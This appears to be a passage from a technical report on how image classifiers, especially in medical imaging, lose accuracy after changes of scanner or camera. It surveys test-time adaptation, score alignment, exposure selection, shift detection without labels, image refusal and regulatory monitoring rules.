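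The adapted network did worse than the original in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and strength. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, on which the original network was already at least 90% accurate. The stored averages came from the whole training set, so replacing them with averages from 200 pictures probably added more error than it removed.

The method did less well on real photographs. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of it on automatic-exposure photographs from ImageNet-ES, the set of photographs of a screen described earlier. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 39.2% to 30.7% with one version and 34.2% with the other. On a follow-up dataset of subjects that do not emit light, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 15.8% and 20.0% with the two versions, but EfficientNet-B0's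 fell from 19.9% to 15.0% and 17.5%. New averages cannot restore the detail lost in badly exposed photographs.

Recalculating the layer's averages also depends on which pictures are in the batch. If a feature averages 10 for kettles and 0 for chairs, an evenly mixed batch has an average of 5, with kettles above it and chairs below. In a batch of kettles alone, the average is 10, so the layer subtracts what distinguishes kettles from chairs. A batch of one or two pictures causes a similar problem. Collecting a large, varied set of pictures before recalculating the averages reduces both problems.

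Vision transformers commonly use layer normalisation instead, which calculates its averages within each image. Many foundation models therefore have no stored averages to replace, so this remedy can't be used on them.

### Training towards confident answers

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, recalculates the averages and then goes a step further by training the network on the new, unlabelled images. It changes only a and b in the normalisation layers, in the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions:

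H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to category c. With two categories, entropy is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% each, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0 for complete certainty. Lowering it makes the network more confident. The hope is that accuracy will rise too, because confident predictions tend to be right more often.

Tent did well on simulated corruptions, and many later methods followed its approach. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's comparison, it gained 13.3 points on average. Recalculating the averages alone gained 12.2, so most of the benefit came from that step. The network remained stable over 256 consecutive batches in which the type of corruption kept changing.

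However, entropy measures only confidence. A network that gives every picture the same label with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. Researchers use the term "collapse" for a drift towards this state.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show how entropy minimisation can make a model collapse on lymph node images from the Camelyon hospitals. They trained a network on one hospital's images and adapted it to others, where about half of the images showed tumours. At one new hospital, adaptation improved the share of images classified as normal from 63% to 52%. At another, the share rose from 85% to 100%.

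Before adaptation, the network labelled only 15% of all images from the second hospital as tumours, so it missed at least 70% of the tumour images. The features of the missed images had moved across the boundary into the region that the network labels as normal. Entropy minimisation pushes features away from the boundary without moving the boundary, so it made these wrong answers more confident and moved more tumour images to the normal side.

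Over all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the average balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on many pairs it fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Nielen and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing each image's entropy by the share of images with the same predicted label. If the network labels 85% of images normal and 15% tumours, the two groups then influence training equally. Average balanced accuracy rose to 96.5%, with no collapse on any pair. They acknowledge that the method may do worse when the mix of labels is uneven. Half the Camelyon test images showed tumours, so the results don't show how well the method would work where tumours are rare.

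Rare categories are a particular concern when a network outlines an object, because most pixels belong to the background. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes how entropy minimisation can then favour the background until the predicted outline is useless.

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Tent on images that arrived sorted by category and on images that arrived one at a time. The images came from ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 categories, at the highest corruption severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

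| Network | No adaptation | Tent, pictures in order of category | Tent, one picture at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 |

With batch normalisation and batches of one picture, the network did no better than guessing. Group normalisation, like layer normalisation, calculates its averages within each picture, which prevented the worst losses. But neither method prevented collapse. When the 15 corruptions were mixed, Tent lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with group normalisation to 13.4% and that of the transformer with layer normalisation to 16.5%.

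Niu and colleagues found that collapse often followed a few images with an unusually strong influence on the weights. Their method, SAR², ignores images with high entropy, makes training less sensitive to the rest, and penalises features that favour particular categories. It also restores the original weights if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. With images sorted by category, SAR² reached 51.7% on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation and 64.6% on the transformer.

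Small batches also cause problems for vision-language models. *CAMA* (2026) adapts these models and corrects the error in estimates made from few images. On CIFAR-10-C, the correction raised accuracy by 0.5% with 16 images per batch and by 7.0% with four. With four images, it also reduced the standard deviation between repeated runs from 4.09 to 0.20.

Tent's favorable results come from tests on simulated corruptions. On the automatic-exposure photographs from ImageNet-ES, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to 32.0%. The evidence for using Tent on pictures from a new camera is therefore much weaker than the tests on simulated corruptions suggest.

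### Matching the new scores to the old ones

A less invasive approach corrects only the final score, without changing the image or the network. One version is unsupervised prediction alignment, which Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. Several of them worked at Kheiron, the maker of Mia.

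The method needs a reference set of scores from the old scanner and a set from the new one. It replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank:

x* = F_old⁻¹(F_new(x))

The method replaces a score x from the new scanner with F_old⁻¹(F_new(x)), where F_new(x) is the share of scores on the new scanner that are no higher than x, and F_old⁻¹ gives the score with the same share below it on the old scanner. If a score of 0.7 is higher than 90% of scores on the new scanner, and 0.4 is higher than 90% on the old one, the method turns 0.7 into 0.4. The operating point stays the same. The correction also keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot change the AUC.

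The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on images from three other manufacturers' machines. For each machine, they fitted the correction to 1,000 women and tested it on 2,500 others, repeating this 500 times with new random selections. The table shows Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing.

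| Scanner | Country | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | Britain | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | Britain | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The correction more than doubled Youden's index on the IMS Giotto machine and hardly changed it on the other two. It was still useful on those two because the index can stay the same while the balance between sensitivity and specificity changes. For example, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives the same index as 80% with 80%, but produces many more false alarms. This balance had shifted on all three machines, and the correction largely restored it. It did the same for a tumour detector on Camelyon images from two new hospitals, where the index was about 0.86 before and after.

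Unlike moving the threshold, correcting the scores can also keep them meaningful as probabilities. In one example, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.13 on the old scanner. On a new scanner, it was 0.29 before correction and 0.14 after.

About 250 women, with four images each, were enough to restore the balance on the new mammography scanners. At a cancer rate of about 2%, only about five of them would have cancer, so the correction depends almost entirely on the scores of healthy women. The number of women needed also depends on the threshold. If a service recalls 5% of women, only 12 or 13 of the 250 scores lie above the threshold, so its position is less certain than if it were near the middle of the scores.

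Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated continuous use, with 250 women a week and a correction fitted to images from the previous two weeks. They fitted each scanner separately so that an update to one would not affect the others. When they sharpened the images to imitate a software update, the balance shifted suddenly but recovered quickly. Under this scheme, the correction used in the first week after an update is still fitted only to images made before it.

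The method assumes that the model separates healthy from diseased patients about as well on the new scanner as on the old one. It cannot reverse a loss of AUC like the one on the noisier scanner C in the earlier example.

### When the patients change instead of the scanner

The method also assumes that the disease is about as common among the new patients as among the old ones. The two-scanner example shows what happens if it is not. Suppose a hospital keeps scanner A, on which healthy patients average 100 and diseased patients 130, with a threshold of 115. The share of patients with the disease falls from 50% to 10%, perhaps because doctors start referring people with milder symptoms. The average score then falls from 115 to

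0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 130 = 103

A correction that aligns the averages adds 12 to every score, although the scanner is working as before. Healthy patients now average 112, just below the threshold, and specificity falls from 93% to 62%. Among 900 healthy patients, false alarms rise from 60 to 344. Sensitivity rises from 93% to almost 100%, but this finds only about six or seven more of the 100 diseased patients.

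Matching the whole distribution, as prediction alignment does, makes this worse. Half of the old scores were above 115, so half of the new ones will be too, and the model will flag 500 of 1,000 patients. At most 100 of those flagged have the disease, so at least 400 are false alarms and specificity is at most about 56%.

ComBat makes the same mistake if it has no information on who is ill, because it attributes the lower average to the scanner. Batch normalisation can cause the same error inside the network. If we treat the score as a feature and recalculate its average, the threshold moves from 115 to 103, and specificity is again 62%. One-slide calibration in pathology reduces this risk by comparing similar-looking tissue from the two scanners.

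The shape of the score distribution sometimes shows that the patients have changed. Here the standard deviation of all the scores falls from 18.0 to 13.5, whereas an offset alone would have left it at 18.0. But a new scanner can also change the spread, so unlabelled scores alone cannot establish whether the patients have changed.

This problem is much smaller in breast screening because nearly all the women screened are healthy. If the share with cancer fell from 0.8% to 0.4%, the average in the example would move by only 0.12 and specificity by about 0.2 points. But a change among the healthy women, such as a different mix of ages or breast densities, could still shift the scores.

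If the hospital knows how common the disease is among its new patients, it can choose a reference set with the same share. With 10% diseased patients in both sets, both averages are 103, so the correction is 0. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can look for other causes, and monitoring the patients' characteristics as well as the scores. They also note that regulators control changes to approved medical devices, so a supplier would have to agree the correction procedure with regulators in advance.

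### Choosing the exposure to suit the model

All these corrections start from an existing image, but a camera still pointing at the scene can take a better one. Baek and colleagues' method, Lens, photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The model classifies each photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the most confident prediction. Lens does not change the network's weights, so they cannot collapse.

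The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the networks tested. "Best fixed" is the single combination of settings that did best on average over all networks and scenes. The researchers needed the correct labels to find it.

| Network | Screen, automatic | Screen, best fixed | Screen, Lens | Non-luminous, automatic | Non-luminous, best fixed | Non-luminous, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
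| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 81.2 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 45.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 60.0 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 30.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3 | 90.7 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Lens beat automatic exposure by a wide margin in every case. It also clearly beat the best fixed setting on photographs of a screen, but on subjects that do not emit light its advantage was only 0.4 to 5.1 points. A factory with steady lighting might therefore get most of the benefit by testing a few settings once on labelled pictures.

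Taking all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds per scene. Most of that time went on long exposures, and the 18 quickest settings took 0.16 seconds in total. Using just these 18 settings hardly changed ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs of a screen, which went from 73.8% to 73.7%. On non-luminous subjects, its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because short exposures left many of these pictures too dark. Six randomly chosen settings took 0.53 seconds and gave 26.9%.

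Lens relies on the model's confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, therefore choose exposures differently for CLIP, a vision-language model. Their method, MVP, calculates the averages and variances of the model's internal features for each photograph and keeps the photographs whose values are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes altered copies of these photographs, discards the least certain predictions and takes a majority vote among the rest. MVP also compares averages, but its candidate photographs all show the same scene, so differences between them come mainly from the exposure.

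CLIP's accuracy on photographs of a screen was 49.0% with automatic exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with MVP. On photographs of non-luminous subjects, it was 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Methods that adapted CLIP after the photograph was taken reached at most 58.2% on the automatic-exposure pictures of a screen, but the best of them reached 84.9% on pictures selected by Lens. Better exposure therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Digitally changing the brightness and colour of the automatic-exposure pictures did not help.

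MVP with 27 photographs took about four times as long as classifying a single automatic exposure. With six, it took about as long as automatic exposure and still reached 86.7% on the screen pictures. Im and colleagues recommend MVP for still scenes where accuracy matters most, such as inspection or surveillance, because a moving object would change between shots.

Both studies varied a camera's exposure, not its make, and exposure control cannot correct for a different colour filter or sharpening algorithm. The firm that receives customers' phone pictures could use such a method only through an app that controls the phone's camera. The method would not help with archived pictures. With X-rays and CT, each extra exposure would also increase the patient's radiation dose.

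## Detecting a shift and estimating its cost without labels

A supplier can correct for a new device only if someone notices that the images have changed. Unlabelled images from the device can be used to detect a change, and several methods also use them to estimate how many more errors the model makes. These estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from the images alone.

### Comparing two sets of images

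A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. If each image yields one number, developers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F_old(z) is the share of old images with a value of at most z, F_new(z) is the same share for the new images, and the maximum is taken over all z. In the example of scanners A and B, 46% of patients score below 112 on A and 11% on B, so the gap is about 0.35. With 50 images from each scanner, chance alone produces a gap above 0.27 about 5% of the time, so the test would usually detect the change.

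Testing each of the thousands of numbers in a photograph separately gives many chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the accepted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 images in each set, a gap must then exceed about 0.38 to count as a shift if there are 32 tests, or about 0.48 if there are 3,072, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. The tests would usually miss a gap of 0.35 in one of those values.

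Developers therefore reduce each image to fewer numbers first. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing so on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise to the test images, rotated and zoomed them, or removed some images of one category, and counted how often each test detected the change. The table shows the average detection rates for different numbers of test images.

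| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 features from an untrained network | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| The model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's predicted categories | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Origins guessed by a new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing the model's outputs is called black-box shift detection because it needs no access to the model's internals. It takes little extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities. Its theory covers only label shift, but Rabanser and colleagues found that it also worked well for many other changes. It can miss a change that leaves the overall mix of outputs the same. For example, if a new phone makes the model mistake as many kettles for chairs as chairs for kettles, the share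 of each prediction does not change.

For the last row, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the data to tell new images from old ones, then checked whether it beat guessing on the other half. This method takes more images because the classifier has to learn the difference first. In a later simulation with 130,486 retinal photographs, Lisa Koch and colleagues (2024) found that such a classifier did best overall. It always detected a change in image quality with 1,000 photographs, but needed over 30,000 to detect a change in the ratio of men to women.

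Pooling images from several devices also makes a change in one device harder to detect. With 100 images, the test on output probabilities detected 64% of the shifts when Rabanser and colleagues altered every image, but 25% when they altered one in ten. A hospital that replaces one of its ten scanners should therefore test that scanner's images separately.

### Harmless changes and faint ones

A test that detects a shift shows that the images differ, but the difference may not matter for the model. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the viewing angles in COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides. The tests easily distinguished the other half, yet the classifier was as accurate on it as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes differ slightly in shape and slant. The p-value, the probability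 of so large a difference arising by chance, was below one in a billion, but the shift did not harm accuracy. Given enough images, a test will detect almost any difference, so a tiny p-value is a poor predictor of the number of errors.

A shift that barely changes the images but harms the program's performance is more dangerous. The mammography upgrade in Scotland hardly changed how the images looked, but it greatly increased the AI reader's recalls. A test on the scores would have detected that change quickly, because the scores of healthy women moved too. An update that changed only the appearance of cancers would be much harder to detect. If 0.8% of women have cancer, the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the update could differ by at most 0.008, even if the program gave every cancer a low score after the update. A difference of that size is significant at the 5% level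 only with about 58,000 examinations from before the update and as many from after it. By then, the program would have read the examinations of about 460 women with cancer since the update.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's average confidence gives a more direct estimate of its accuracy. If its probabilities are calibrated, this average equals the share of images it classifies correctly. But a classifier calibrated on the old device is often miscalibrated on a new one, as Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell classifiers were, and its average confidence is then a poor estimate of its accuracy.

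Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident predictions instead. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled images from the old source to choose a threshold t, so that the share of images with a score below t equals the error rate:

P_old(s(x) < t) = error rate on old images

Here s(x) measures how confident the model is about image x. The estimated error rate on the new images is the share that score below the same threshold t. For example, if the model gets 10% of the old images wrong and 10% of the old images score below 0.7, then t is 0.7. If 25% of the new images score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25%.

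Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that uses the share of images on which two models disagree as the estimated error rate. The table shows how far, on average, estimated accuracy was from true accuracy, in percentage points, for models calibrated on the old data.

| Test images | Average confidence | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and artworks | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
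| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cells under a microscope (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Animals (LIVING-17), familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals (LIVING-17), new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three methods on all these datasets, often by a wide margin. Its advantage was smallest on the microscope images, which come from different batches of experiments and probably resemble a change of device more closely than the other datasets do. All three methods did much worse on kinds of animal absent from the training set.

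ATC fails when the model from scanner A is used on scanner B. On scanner A, the model's accuracy is 93%, and 6.7% of its scores lie within about 2.5 points of the operating point of 115. That share roughly matches the error rate, so ATC counts scores in this band as likely errors. On scanner B, about 9% of scores fall in the band, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 91%. The true accuracy is 65%, because most healthy patients now score above 115, many of them so far above it that the model classifies them as ill with high confidence. Average confidence also misses the drop, staying at about 93%. A two-sample test with 50 images per scanner would usually have detected the shift, but the hospital could still have been misled about how much accuracy had fallen.

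Garg and colleagues give conditions under which ATC is exact. In their simple model, one feature determines the label and another is a shortcut. The estimate stays correct if the shortcut becomes more or less reliable, but it is too optimistic if the range of the first feature narrows, which a camera with lower contrast could cause.

### Agreement between models and the accuracy line

Agreement between models is informative only if their errors differ. Two models that both learned scanner A's rule would agree on every image from scanner B and both be wrong on 35% of them. Networks trained with different random seeds usually disagree on some images, but they can still rely on the same shortcut.

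Several models can also be used to predict how accurate a new one will be on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated many models on pairs of datasets, one like the training data and one shifted. When the two accuracies were rescaled and plotted against each other, the models lay close to a straight line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different network designs, amounts of training data and training times. A developer who has labelled phone pictures could therefore plot the accuracies of a few old models and use the line to predict a new model's accuracy on phone pictures from its accuracy on studio pictures.

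*Agreement-on-the-Line* finds the line without those labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. Leaving out the rescaling, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of studio pictures and 70% of phone pictures, and another pair on 80% and 50%. The line through these points is

phone = 2 × studio − 110

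A network with 85% accuracy on labelled studio pictures would then have an estimated accuracy of 60% on phone pictures.

The line is an empirical pattern, and it has exceptions that are directly relevant to changes of device. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of CIFAR-10's simulated corruptions and for Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Performance on familiar images was also a poor guide to performance on new ones for D'Amour and colleagues' retinal networks and for DinoBloom-L on blood cells.

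The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar images do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the label, can be enough to cause this. One explanation is that a network can memorise mislabelled images by giving weight to irrelevant features. These weights may do little harm while the features vary as they did in training, but much more once a new device changes them.

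### One set of images and two error rates

No refinement could make these methods work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new image distribution, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one P(Y|X) for those images.

In the earlier pneumonia example, 2% of patients have the disease in summer, and the faint shadow is visible on 5.9% of X-rays. If this share rises to 14%, one explanation is label shift, in which 20% of patients now have pneumonia and the disease looks the same as before. Another is covariate shift, in which a shadow still means a 17% chance of pneumonia but has become more common. If a program flags every shadow, 71% of its alarms are correct under the first explanation and 17% under the second. The images are identical in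 both cases, so no calculation on the images alone can determine which explanation is correct.

Importance weighting gives the new error rate if the hospital knows the shift is a covariate shift and the old images cover the new ones, as in the earlier example with phones A and B. A change of scanner may meet neither condition. Information from outside the images, such as a record of what the hospital changed, can then help more than another estimation method.

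### Predicting the loss from image measurements

Another approach is to learn from past shifts which differences between images reduced a model's performance. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues tried this in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), using heart ultrasound images from six datasets. They trained networks to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and measured how much the Dice score dropped when they applied a network to a different dataset. They then trained regression models to predict the drop for each image from measurements of brightness, texture, sharpness and geometry.

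On held-out pairs of datasets, the best regression model explained 61% of the variation in the loss (an R² of 0.61), with an average error of 0.08 in the Dice score. It did about as well on new target datasets, but the R² fell to 0.48 when the network's training dataset was new to the regression. The most useful predictor was an image's distance from the most similar training images.

The models with the best results used measurements of the ventricle's position, which require an outline of the ventricle. Models that used only measurements of the whole image reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.48. Training the models also requires labelled images from several earlier transfers. A supplier with customers at many hospitals might have these, but a single hospital probably would not.

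The study also confirms that datasets that are easy to tell apart can cause different drops in score. A simple classifier identified an image's dataset with a balanced accuracy of 97%. Yet a network trained on the Unity dataset scored 0.923 on its own test images, 0.909 on HMC-QU and 0.780 on EchoNet-Pediatric. The drop also depended on which dataset was used for training. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS. The gap in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the same whichever dataset comes first, so it cannot predict both results.

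Part of the loss arose because the datasets framed the fan-shaped ultrasound images differently. Cropping every image to the fan and keeping its proportions raised one network's score on a new dataset from 0.296 to 0.777. Equalising brightness and contrast left the datasets almost as easy to tell apart as before. The scanner's manufacturer seemed to matter less than the dataset, although the researchers could identify which manufacturer's scanner produced each image in only three datasets.

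### Refusing individual images

A program can also judge images one at a time, rather than as a set, and decline to answer when an image looks too unusual or too poor in quality. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish drift from a single outlier by the response each calls for. After a drift, staff may have to retrain or withdraw the model, but when only one image is an outlier, staff assume the model still works and set that image aside.

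Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) caution in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a model can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. They recommend judging a filter that rejects unfamiliar images by how many of the model's wrong predictions it catches. A filter that refuses every picture from a new phone would score perfectly at recognising unfamiliar pictures, even if the model classified most of them correctly.

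Refusing images can burden patients. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' retinas. The system refused blurred or dark photographs to avoid wrong diagnoses, and in the first six months it refused 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made good photographs harder to take. Nurses could sometimes read the refused photographs, but the system's protocol still called for sending those patients to a specialist, which could mean travelling to another town and taking time off work.

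The share of patients with a refused photograph can be higher than the share of photographs refused. If the photograph of each eye had an independent 21% chance of being refused, 38% of patients would have at least one refusal. Refusals probably cluster in the same patients and badly lit rooms, so the true share would be lower. A stricter quality threshold prevents more wrong answers but sends more healthy people for unnecessary examinations. The right balance depends on the clinic's lighting, its equipment and the distance to the nearest specialist, so developers cannot find it with a test set of good photographs.

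### Checks after a change of device

The simplest check is to read the metadata in each image file. Medical image files usually follow the DICOM standard, whose header has fields for the manufacturer, model and software version. Phone pictures often carry similar information, though many apps remove it when people share them. A program that reads these fields can report a new scanner or software version at the first image, before it has enough images for a statistical test.

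Headers may be incomplete, as in most of the echocardiography datasets, and may not record a worn detector, a different stain or changed processing settings. A test on the images can catch some of these changes, so it complements a header check.

After a change, a small set of labelled images can resolve much of the uncertainty that remains after checking unlabelled ones. On scanner B, 20 patients known to be healthy would be enough to reveal the problem, because the model would flag about 14 of them, compared with one or two on scanner A. Detecting smaller losses in accuracy requires more labels. With 400 labelled images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is barely enough to distinguish 90% from 93%. Checking sensitivity to a rare disease is harder still, because most of the labelled images will show healthy patients.

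Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new source. In their experiments, labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images gave a good approximation of the new accuracy. These are the most unusual images, though, so the model may do worse on them than on the new images as a whole. A random sample of the new images avoids this bias.

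*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) argues for repeating local validation throughout a product's use instead of relying on one study before release, and accepts that this may need more resources. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* adds that hospitals should be able to return to an earlier version or work without the AI. A screening service would therefore need to keep enough radiologists to read the images if it had to stop using the AI.

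### Rules on monitoring and updates

Most medical AI products are locked, meaning the model does not change after a regulator authorises it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and describes how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, changes within its limits need no further submission. A plan could, for instance, cover setting a new threshold for each version of a scanner's software. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding. The FDA first issued it in final form in December 2024, according to *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), and issued a later version in August 2025.

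These plans cover changes to the AI product. If a hospital upgrades its scanner, the product's input changes but the product does not, so the plan helps only once someone has noticed the change. US fault reporting may not help anyone notice it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database, which found that a covariate shift does not count as a reportable event.

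In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. Newsbeast notes that Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, subject to transitional deadlines. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not need a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. But Afdideh and colleagues point out that the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's plans, and that it is still unclear which changes are substantial enough to require reassessment.

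Neither set of rules specifies which statistical test to use or what threshold should trigger action. Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden developed AEGIS to provide both. Each time a manufacturer retrains a model, the system approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. It also raises a separate alarm if the version already in use may be at risk, so it can reject an update and warn about the current model at the same time.

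AEGIS detects drift by running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature and combining the results into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it on intensive-care records from two hospitals, not on images. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the warning threshold of 0.30. With 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and with 500 all of them did, without false alarms. The second hospital's average score rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, although the difference between the hospitals was the same. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a shift in a small clinic's batches that it would detect in a large hospital's.

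The researchers also applied AEGIS to networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, adding training data in stages from patients before surgery and after treatment. The seventh version had a Dice score of 0.742 on a fixed set of test scans and 0.892 on the incoming scans. The eleventh scored higher on the incoming scans, at 0.931, but its score on the fixed set fell to 0.707, so AEGIS rejected the update. Rejecting it protects patients whose scans resemble the fixed set, but a hospital whose scans all resemble the incoming ones might be better off with the rejected version.

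A fall in the Dice score from 0.748 to 0.745 triggered one alarm in this test, a tiny change compared with the standard deviation of about 0.3 between scans. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative and say manufacturers must derive their own from an analysis of the clinical risks. The Dice scores also require experts to outline the tumours in incoming scans, so this part of the monitoring still depends on labels.
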